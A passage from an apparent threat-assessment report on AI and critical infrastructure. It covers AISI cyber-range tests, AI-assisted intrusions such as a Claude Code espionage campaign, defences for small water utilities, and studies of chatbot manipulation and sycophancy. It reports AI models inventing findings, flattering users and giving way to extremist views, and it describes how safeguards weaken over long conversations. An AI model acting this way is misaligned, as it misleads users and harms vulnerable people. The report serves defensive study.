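| Zero Energy | A better-defended office network | Not yet built | GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs by December |

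Cooling Tower is the simulated range most relevant to power and water. Before Mythos Preview, the best models completed fewer than two of its seven steps on average. An early version of Mythos Preview also failed to solve the range, but AISI found that the model had got stuck on the office-computer sections, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model then solved the whole range, including the industrial part, although the exercise is far simpler than a real plant.

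Attackers can also improve their results by spending more. AISI found that raising a model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes, improved performance by up to 59% and required no extra technical skill from the person running it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for two of Anthropic's models. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46 and got as far through The Last Ones as the older of the two. AISI has estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete this range, or about 20 in a more recent estimate.

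These early ranges contained deliberate weaknesses and had no active defenders. Zero Energy, which AISI built with advice from the NCSC, has stronger security and no planted route in. It simulates the network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, not an energy company as its name suggests. The model's task was to take control of the research section.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Five hours was unusually quick for that model, whose median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

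The two models found routes that nobody had prepared for them. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, a kind of problem-solving AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. So AI isn't limited to the old weaknesses that most attackers still use.

AISI lists several reasons why a real attack could be harder. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and the range had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. The range's software lacked the latest updates, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But some conditions made the test harder than many real attacks. The network was small and tidy, without the forgotten old systems that many organisations have, and no human expert was guiding the models.

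In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC called the result a major step change and said all organisations should reconsider their risk. The result applies most directly to an infrastructure company's office network. If an AI agent can take over a fairly well-defended one for a few hundred dollars, the company should give more weight to whatever separates that network from its industrial controllers.

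### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography keeps outsiders from reading or forging messages, payments and remote commands. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that tests of their unreleased models had independently revealed flaws in the mathematics behind some widely used internet cryptography. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the NSA, the US codebreaking agency, and two other US bodies had said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that nobody has publicly named the affected standards or explained whether the findings break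 or only weaken them. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the middle of 2027. Power and water companies will probably take longer, because their equipment stays in service for decades.

### The balance between attack and defence

In June 2026, experts writing for the US National Academies judged that AI would probably favour attackers in the near term but could favour defenders later. Galvin's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) summarises their reasons. AI already reduces the time, expertise and effort an attack takes. Defenders could benefit later if AI let them look for flaws, fix them, watch for intruders and respond to attacks continuously, instead of checking their systems from time to time.

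AISI's tests and the NCSC's reports of attacks support the first reason well, but it doesn't settle the matter by itself, since defenders can use the same models. However, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin reported in September. At a waterworks, for example, an attacker whose AI agent makes a mistake may lose one chance to break in, while an operator whose agent shuts off the wrong device could interrupt the water supply. The operator therefore has to test such tools carefully and keep people in charge of them, which takes time.

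Some evidence also supports the more hopeful prediction. Horne said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux project, whose software runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in its core code in one month. If software makers can find most flaws before attackers do, attackers will have fewer to use. The cryptography findings are similar, because the companies say that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

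However, a flaw is only fixed once the equipment's owner installs the update. A power company may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and the maker of an old controller may no longer provide updates. AI could therefore make well-maintained office software much safer while leaving older plants almost as exposed as before, so attackers are likely to keep their advantage longer against infrastructure than against most other targets.

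The National Academies' experts think restricting access to the most advanced models may give defenders more time, but AISI's July tests suggest it won't be much. The best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the larger improvements that closed models have made since April 2026. But even if the gap doubled, many operators would need longer than that to replace old equipment.

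Industrial defenders have some advantages. A pumping station does much the same thing every day, so an unusual command should be easier to spot there than on a busy office network. Operators can also disconnect controllers from the internet, keep independent safety systems and train staff to run the plant by hand. These measures work even if the attacker has a better AI model than the defender.

The near-term part of the National Academies' judgement is therefore better supported than the long-term part, which depends on investments that companies and governments may not make. Nadya Bliss, one of the experts, warns that security will keep getting less attention than new AI capabilities unless the incentives change. Even with better incentives, a small town's water company may know which controllers it should replace but be unable to pay for them.

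## Infrastructure attacks in 2025 and 2026 and the part AI played

Hackers stole data in the 2025 and 2026 attacks where AI use is best documented, but there is no public evidence that they used AI in the attacks that disrupted water and power. The closest link between AI and such disruption is a US government warning from August 2026 that unnamed hackers were using AI to prepare attacks on industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves.

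| Event | Who is blamed | Reported harm | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, September 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Data theft from a handful of targets | Strong |
| Intrusions at energy companies, July 2026 | Nobody named | Stolen data and passwords | Second-hand |
| Intrusions at US water utilities, summer 2026 | Iran-linked hackers | Changes in water pressure, precautionary boil-water notices | None public |
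| Shutdown of a British power plant, July 2026 | Iran-linked hackers | Four days offline | None public |
| Preparations against US industrial controllers, August 2026 | Nobody named | None described | Stated by five US agencies, without published proof |

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed somebody using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations in several countries. The company spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and alerting victims and the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful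 intrusions.

People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, but Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours working on a way into a system, and a person then spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and the human part took 5 to 20 minutes.

These figures measure AI's share of the work, not how much more the group achieved by using it. If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle attack five to ten times as many organisations. The gain was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It may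 now be a smaller one, since newer models have taken over whole simulated networks without human help.

The evidence that the hackers used AI is unusually strong, because Anthropic could see what they asked Claude to do. Outsiders can't check the attribution to China, because the company did not publish its reasons. It is also unclear what the group could have done without Claude, since it was well funded and relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download.

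Nobody has reported that the campaign interrupted a service or damaged equipment. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, but what those teams did with it is not publicly known.

### Other attacks that used AI

Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the accounts (67.3%) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. The second use matters more for infrastructure, because an intruder who starts in a power company's office network still has to reach the computers that run the plant.

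The share of account holders whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic suggests that AI is making attackers more dangerous. That may be so, but the share could also have risen because the company's investigators got better at finding serious attackers. The ratings come from Anthropic's own scoring system, and it selected these accounts because it knew enough about them to analyse their methods.

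In the study, the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This makes attribution harder, because investigators can no longer tell much about attackers from the range of techniques they use. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion in its September 2026 misuse report, which described lone individuals running campaigns that would once have needed a team of specialists.

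That report also describes an espionage group that Anthropic links to the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI at every stage. It took email from at least eight organisations, software for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. This was the closest they came to physical disruption, but Anthropic did not report that anyone had interfered with a charger. None of these attackers used Anthropic's strongest models.

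A more direct attack on infrastructure companies reportedly took place in early July 2026. The Chinese trade publication CBINEWS (2026) reports in *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线* ("Autonomous AI attacks approach the red line of 'kinetic disaster'") that hackers used a system built on open-source AI agents to break into a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies and steal data and passwords. The article summarizes foreign reporting and names neither the attackers nor the companies, so the case deserves less weight than those Anthropic observed itself. If the hackers also ran the underlying model on their own computers, no AI company will have records that could confirm the attack.

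### The water intrusions of summer 2026

Hackers had attacked American water systems in similar ways before. In late 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group with ties to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, claimed an attack on a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The attack caused no major disruption, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). AWWA's *Cyber threats expected on water systems* (2026) recounts that other attacks on water systems in that period forced some utilities to run equipment by hand temporarily.

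The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Within a week or so, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was urging water utilities to prepare for more attacks. On 7 April, the EPA, the FBI and other agencies warned that Iran-affiliated hackers were attacking control equipment in the water and energy sectors, according to Insurance Journal's *US Warns of Iran-Linked Cyber Hacks on Water, Energy Systems* (2026).

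The attacks increased sharply in July. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said that hackers had targeted more than 100 water systems that month and disrupted some of them (Abdullahi, 2026, *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*). By early August, dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). The first figure is probably higher than the second because hackers can target a utility without getting in.

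The known harm was limited. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that hackers changed the water pressure in some towns and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Dirty water can seep into pipes whenever pressure falls, so such a notice doesn't mean that hackers had contaminated the supply.

Two water systems in Georgia disclosed breaches in August. One of them, in Clayton County, had temporarily lost service in some areas, and officials were still investigating whether a cyberattack was the cause (Kann and Yamanouchi, 2026, *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?*).

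Iran is the main suspect, though CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* treats its responsibility as likely but not proven. The paper points out that the attackers targeted controllers, which matches earlier attacks linked to CyberAv3ngers. It also argues that Iran's cyber operations are meant to spread fear, and that the public should not be scared yet. On that reading, even a brief loss of water pressure in a small town could serve Iran's purpose if it made national news.

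The case against Iran became stronger on 30 November, when Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an investigation of CyberAv3ngers. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises the findings. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the group built up the means to reach controllers from several manufacturers, and its targets included American water utilities and the British energy sector. However, the activity ThreatRoundup lists as confirmed by network data took place in November 2025 and March 2026. This evidence shows preparation by a plausible culprit, but doesn't by itself prove who carried out each of the summer's intrusions.

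### The advisory of 19 August

On 19 August 2026, the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a joint warning about a widely used family of controllers. The agencies said that hackers were using AI to write short programs for getting into the controllers or interfering with them. The hackers were most interested in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings.

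The agencies think the hackers were probably studying their targets and improving their tools so that they could disrupt services later. The hackers had searched the internet for vulnerable equipment and had also got into poorly protected controllers. The agencies report no damage from this activity and don't say who was responsible.

They are more definite about AI, which they say is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working attack tools. They don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts, or compare the hackers' progress with what they could have done without it. Intelligence agencies may have good reasons for withholding such details, but the public has to take the claim largely on trust.

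If the agencies are right, this is the clearest public case of AI helping hackers prepare to disrupt infrastructure. Brian Proctor, the chief executive of the security company Frenos, told Greig that the activity was "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half would take little effort once the first was done. That last claim is doubtful as a general rule, because each plant works differently and may have independent safety systems. It is more plausible for a small waterworks where a controller has few protections and an intruder can change its settings directly.

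### Whether AI played a part in the water intrusions

Two days before the advisory, CBINEWS reported that there was no evidence of AI use in the water intrusions. Most victims were small community systems whose controllers anyone could reach over the internet, often with weak passwords or default ones that a hacker could use without much help from AI. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos, who saw the same pattern in Minnesota, called it "very low-hanging fruit", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

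The advisory does not contradict this. Some of the same hackers may be involved, since federal agencies said in July that Iran-affiliated groups were targeting Siemens and other controllers. But the agencies did not say that anyone used AI-generated scripts in the intrusions that changed water pressure.

News coverage made the connection sound firmer. Sabin's article, headlined "AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities," discussed the advisory together with the water attacks and the British plant. The experts it quoted made the narrower point that AI reduces the time and knowledge an attacker needs to exploit existing weaknesses. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks said that attackers once might have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before they could target it.

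Later reporting has not supplied the missing evidence. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of the Unit 42 investigation, the group gained access through controllers that were reachable from the internet and used legitimate engineering software rather than malware. Siemens found no previously unknown flaws in its industrial products. The summary does not mention AI, but it focuses on the group's servers and network traffic, which would reveal little about whether members had asked a chatbot for help.

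AI may have played a part that outsiders can't see, because a hacker who asks a model to explain a manual leaves no trace of that at the waterworks. But the Aliquippa attack shows that Iran-linked hackers could reach a water controller in 2023, when AI models were far weaker, and the war gave them an obvious reason to try more often. The summer's intrusions can be explained without AI, and on the public evidence they do not count as AI-enabled threat events.

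### The British power plant

On 22 August, the Telegraph reported that Iran-linked hackers had caused a British power plant to shut down for four days in July. The plant was a small generator that has not been publicly named, according to *Iran-backed hackers shut down UK power plant for four days* (Tracey, 2026). *UK energy alert issued after Iranian cyber attack on power plant* (Tahir, 2026) reports that the suspects have links to the Revolutionary Guard.

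A national grid can usually replace the output of one small generator, so losing a power plant for four days is not necessarily much worse than a drop in water pressure. The UK government said the country's energy system was never at risk, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Iran-linked Cyberattackers Shut Down a UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026).

Too little is known about the attack to say how impressive it was. Mueller told Sabin that neither the type of plant nor the devices the hackers reached had been disclosed. Sabin writes that the break-in prompted the shutdown, which could mean that the hackers stopped the machinery or that the operators switched it off as a precaution. Stopping the machinery would show that the hackers could control the plant, but a precautionary shutdown might show only that they had entered its network.

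Mueller had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. Unit 42 later found that CyberAv3ngers had targeted the British energy sector, which fits that view but doesn't show that the group attacked this plant. No public account contains evidence that the hackers used AI.

### What operators can do

The most useful defence against attacks like those of summer 2026 is to disconnect controllers from the internet so that hackers can't log in to them remotely. CISA urged water utilities to do this as soon as possible, according to Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*.

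Operators first have to know which devices are reachable. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that owners may not realise they are at risk if an outside contractor has remote access to their controllers. The agencies therefore tell operators to list their equipment and pass the warning on to their contractors.

Remote access lets a few employees look after pumps and tanks spread over a large area, and if a utility disconnects the equipment, they may have to drive to each site. A utility that needs remote access can route it all through one protected entry point, with a separate account for each person and a second check besides the password.

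Operators should also install security updates, but updates alone would not have prevented many of the summer's intrusions, because a fully updated controller is still easy to break into if it has a default password. The agencies advise testing updates before installing them on working equipment, but many small utilities will have no spare system to test them on.

If an intruder gets in anyway, staff need to notice quickly. They can set up alerts for controller changes that don't match planned work. They should not rely entirely on the control-room screens, because CyberAv3ngers has developed ways to make them show false readings, according to ThreatRoundup. Employees can check the readings by measuring the water level at the tank or reading a mechanical pressure gauge.

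The last defence is to run the plant by hand. Staff need to know which valves to turn, in what order, and how to keep the water safe while the computers are off. A written plan may not be enough if the only person who knows how to do this has retired, so utilities should rehearse. They also need clean copies of their controllers' programs to restore the equipment afterwards. These preparations help after an ordinary equipment failure too.

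### Why small utilities struggle

Most American water utilities are very small. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) report in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* that about 45,000 systems serve no more than 3,300 people each, compared with roughly 4,500 medium-sized and 450 large ones. Many of the small ones have neither the money nor the staff for proper cybersecurity. Kramer and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of US water systems lack even basic protections.

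Changing a password is easy, but somebody at such a utility has to know the controller exists, understand what else depends on it and be available if something stops working. The person responsible may also be reading meters and repairing pipes. Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys told Sabin that recent federal cuts to cybersecurity services and uncertainty about grants have made outside help harder to count on.

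Small systems were the easiest targets in 2026, but large and medium-sized ones serve most of the population and attract more capable attackers. Kramer and colleagues point to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that penetrated deep into American critical infrastructure. A government that spent all its money on protecting small utilities like those attacked that summer could leave far more people exposed to a less frequent but more serious attack.

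### The withdrawn rule and the help offered since August

The United States has no general cybersecurity requirement for water utilities. In 2023, the EPA tried to create one by issuing a memo that interpreted existing water regulations as covering cybersecurity. States and industry groups challenged the memo in court, and the agency withdrew it.

The EPA can still require utilities to assess their risks and keep emergency plans, and it can order them to correct critical weaknesses in an emergency. But Kramer and colleagues note that many small systems fall outside its authority, and that the agency has no clear legal power to impose broader standards. A new memo would probably meet the same objection, so a lasting requirement needs an act of Congress.

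The summer's attacks increased support for such a law. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, reported growing calls for minimum standards, more money and better sharing of intelligence. Democratic Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would set tiered security standards for utilities and provide $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. The bill had not become law when Kramer and colleagues described it in October.

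$600 million divided equally among the country's roughly 50,000 systems would come to about $12,000 each. That might pay for some equipment and a few days of expert help, but not for a full-time specialist. The money would probably go further if utilities shared specialists, who could find and fix exposed controllers town by town. Without that kind of help, standards could leave a small utility with legal duties it couldn't meet.

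The federal government and Texas are running a pilot programme in which private security companies look for weaknesses in Texan water systems and help to fix them for free. Kramer and colleagues consider this and the other recent efforts well intentioned, but think they leave the underlying causes in place. The programme can fix the weaknesses it finds, but a utility will need help again when a contractor installs the next controller. Kramer and colleagues want stronger defences for large utilities, hands-on help for small ones and federal support for both.

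## How chatbots can manipulate vulnerable people

Large experiments show that chatbots can change people's opinions and persuade them to take small actions, such as signing a petition. No experiment has shown that a chatbot can push a person in crisis towards violence or self-harm, and researchers could not ethically test this, so evidence has to come from simulated conversations, trials with ordinary volunteers and what is known about real users.

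A vulnerable user is a person whose age, illness, isolation or distress makes harmful influence more likely to succeed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A chatbot that gives a voter sound arguments for a new tax is persuading without manipulating. A company that designs a companion app to exploit lonely users' fear of abandonment so that they stay online is manipulating them, even if the app never states anything false. Because the definition requires a deliberate attempt, it excludes products that harm people by accident, though the harm may be just as bad.

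### Hostile operators, violent users and ordinary products

Sometimes the chatbot's operator is the attacker, such as a fraudster or an extremist group looking for recruits. *You Talkin' to Me?* (Allen, 2025) recounts that Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, has warned Parliament about "terrorist chatbots" created to draw users into extreme beliefs. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, Hall thinks the popularity of sexual companion chatbots is a sign that this could work. This is a forecast rather than evidence of a successful recruitment campaign.

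In other cases, a chatbot encourages a user who is already drawn to violence, although its operator doesn't intend it to. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots by posing as users who showed signs of planning violence. Only one consistently discouraged them, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. If such a user carries out an attack and the chatbot's help mattered, the attack is an AI-enabled threat event, but the user is the threat actor.

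An ordinary chatbot can also harm someone without anyone intending it, for example by reinforcing a delusion. Such harm isn't a threat event because there is no attacker.

People often use evidence about one of these situations to make claims about another. A lawsuit over a teenager's death may provide a lot of evidence about a company's product but none about terrorist recruitment. The remedies also differ, since police can arrest a recruiter, while a company has to change a harmful product. But the same chatbot features matter in all these cases, because whatever keeps a lonely person talking to a well-meant companion would also give a recruiter more time with that person.

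### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, even when that means being inaccurate or acting against the user's interests. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a comparison of 11 widely used models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

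*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which sycophantic answers raised participants' ratings of how right they had been in a conflict by about 1.1 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 0.5 points. Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more likely to return to it. People who already had a favourable view of AI became even more convinced that they were right.

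Users reward chatbots for agreeing with them, even when agreement may harm them, which gives companies a reason to keep the behaviour. It is especially risky for someone who believes the neighbours are spying on them, because a doubtful friend might otherwise have made them reconsider.

People can quickly come to rely on a sycophantic chatbot. Peart and colleagues describe a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults in which those given a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

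### Availability, memory and simulated intimacy

Chatbots are available at any hour, cost little or nothing and will discuss a subject for as long as the user wants. In a survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, cited by Peart and colleagues, 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Of those users, 41% mentioned ease of access as a reason and 24% long waits for other support.

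Constant availability helps many of them. Two thirds of the users found chatbots beneficial, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible mental health crisis. But 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These figures are self-reported, so they can't establish what would have happened without a chatbot.

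Heavy chatbot use may also reduce the time people spend with others. In a four-week study of 981 participants that Peart and colleagues cite, those who used a chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

Many chatbots now remember details from earlier conversations and use them in later ones. The largest study of whether knowing the user makes a chatbot more persuasive found only a small effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Tailoring the arguments to the person added 0.43 percentage points to the average change in opinion.

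That result is reassuring about political campaigns but less so about companion apps. The models in the study had details such as a participant's age, party and reasons for an opinion, and one or two conversations in which to use them. An app that someone has confided in every night for months may have stored what that person is ashamed of and whom they have quarrelled with. No experiment of similar size has tested the effect of that kind of information.

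People may also confide more in a machine. Peart and colleagues describe a study in which people who thought a virtual interviewer was fully automated were less afraid of revealing things about themselves than those who thought they were talking to a person. That could help someone too embarrassed to see a doctor, but it could also give a hostile operator material for blackmail.

Companion chatbots go further and simulate friendship or romance. *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), by ISD, a research institute that studies extremism, argues that simulated human connection combined with sycophancy can increase users' emotional reliance on a chatbot and their trust in it, including as a source of advice. ISD calls these conversations "closed loops". Nobody else is present in a private chat to challenge or report an extreme opinion, as somebody might on a public forum.

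ISD tested general-purpose and companion chatbots on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. In one conversation, a companion chatbot gradually gave way to a user hostile to feminism, and by the tenth exchange it had conceded, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*. This example shows that the chatbot's position can shift towards the user's, but not how much a real user's views would have hardened as a result.

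### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and to direct people in distress towards help. These safeguards work best when the danger is obvious from a single message. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so repeatedly agreeing with a user can make it more likely to agree again, and it can miss worrying remarks that appear among ordinary ones.

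*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that open-source models gave safe first replies 85–100% of the time, but that the safety of first replies did not reliably predict later behavior. A company that tests only first replies could therefore think its product is much safer than it is.

Peart and colleagues isolated one reason for this. With three experienced mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios in which a user mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse while asking for help with everyday tasks. Each sign was fairly minor alone but worrying in combination. In some conversations the user mentioned all five in the 21st message, and in others they were spread over the earlier messages. The support workers had decided beforehand what a good reply would be, from gently suggesting support to pausing the task.

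The table gives the share of conversations in which the models met that standard, out of more than 7,400 in total.

| Models | Signs together | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

The information was the same in both columns, so the difference comes from how the user revealed it. The Claude models' results also show that developers can greatly reduce this weakness. Responses that fell short of the standard usually missed or underplayed the user's distress rather than encouraged harm. But a chatbot that fails to detect that someone is becoming psychotic may keep agreeing with them.

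Teenagers who argue with a chatbot may get worse answers. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), researchers from Stanford University and the testing company Vals AI simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When the simulated teenager pushed back against an answer, most chatbots became more likely to overstep limits on diagnosing mental illness or advising on medication and drug misuse. The failure rate rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the chatbot had no special instructions about teenage users.

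Companies report better results from their own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide. Users in OpenAI's example conversations asked for instructions, while those in Peart and colleagues' test only dropped hints, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other. OpenAI has since called it "a difficult, long-term challenge" to recognise risk that becomes clear only over time.

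### Large experiments on persuasion

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how persuasive chatbots are in general. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes and rated it again. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained a month later.

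Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. A hostile operator therefore doesn't need one of the best models or its developer's permission.

Chatbots can also be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations that AI models and human persuaders held with 6,923 people. The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. When the researchers limited the models to human writing speed and message length, the models lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. That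 advantage had come largely from producing far more information in the same time.

A second group of experiments measured actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and asked them to sign real petitions after talking to a chatbot. Persuasive conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. In the comparison with human experts, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

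In nine Google DeepMind studies of manipulation, involving 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and sometimes told it to use manipulative tactics. The model changed some participants' beliefs and behaviour, with the strongest effects on financial decisions and the weakest on health. Using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make it more successful, so counting them in a chatbot's replies is a poor way to estimate its influence.

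In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. The researchers built a chatbot service and had 3,160 people use it for a month. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

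Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. That is equivalent to a change of about 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, compared with 21. The main reason for the difference seems to be that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service, the chatbot never mentioned the subject to 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group.

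This is good evidence that a company would struggle to change its users' politics without their noticing. It is less reassuring about vulnerable people, because someone obsessed with a grievance or a delusion is likely to raise it every day. That gives the chatbot many opportunities to influence them, which it lacked with universal basic income.

### Why opinions in a survey differ from behaviour in a crisis

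Experiments with calm, paid volunteers don't reproduce the conditions in which a person in crisis might turn to violence or self-harm. A volunteer who moves an opinion slider from 40 to 50 risks nothing and can change their mind again the next day. Violence and self-harm can be irreversible, and most people have strong inhibitions against both. A person in crisis may also be sleepless, intoxicated or psychotic, and what they do may depend on whether anyone else is nearby.

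Changes of opinion don't predict even small actions well. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a type of conversation changed people's support for a petition and how much it increased signing. Factual arguments were among the best ways of changing minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who did not yet support the petition, but mostly increased signing among those who already did.

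That last finding may matter for users who are already drawn to violence, since they too may hold the belief without having acted on it yet. But the comparison is loose, because the petitions were lawful and easy to sign, and the participants had no reason to fear the consequences.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. Suppose a chatbot seriously harmed one user in every 10,000. Even if all 3,160 people in a trial the size of Velez and colleagues' had used it, there would be only about a 27% chance that the trial included anyone who was harmed:

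1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.27

Among hundreds of millions of users, the same rate of harm would mean tens of thousands of people harmed. The persuasion experiments therefore can neither demonstrate nor rule out serious harm to a small minority.

Chatbots' ability to persuade can also be useful. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. ISD thinks chatbots could help disrupt extremist beliefs.

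### Testing chatbots for radicalisation

Most safety tests on terrorism measure whether a model would help someone plan an attack or write propaganda. The Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark covers an earlier stage, when a person is still developing a motive for an attack. The foundation grew out of an agreement between governments and technology companies after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019.

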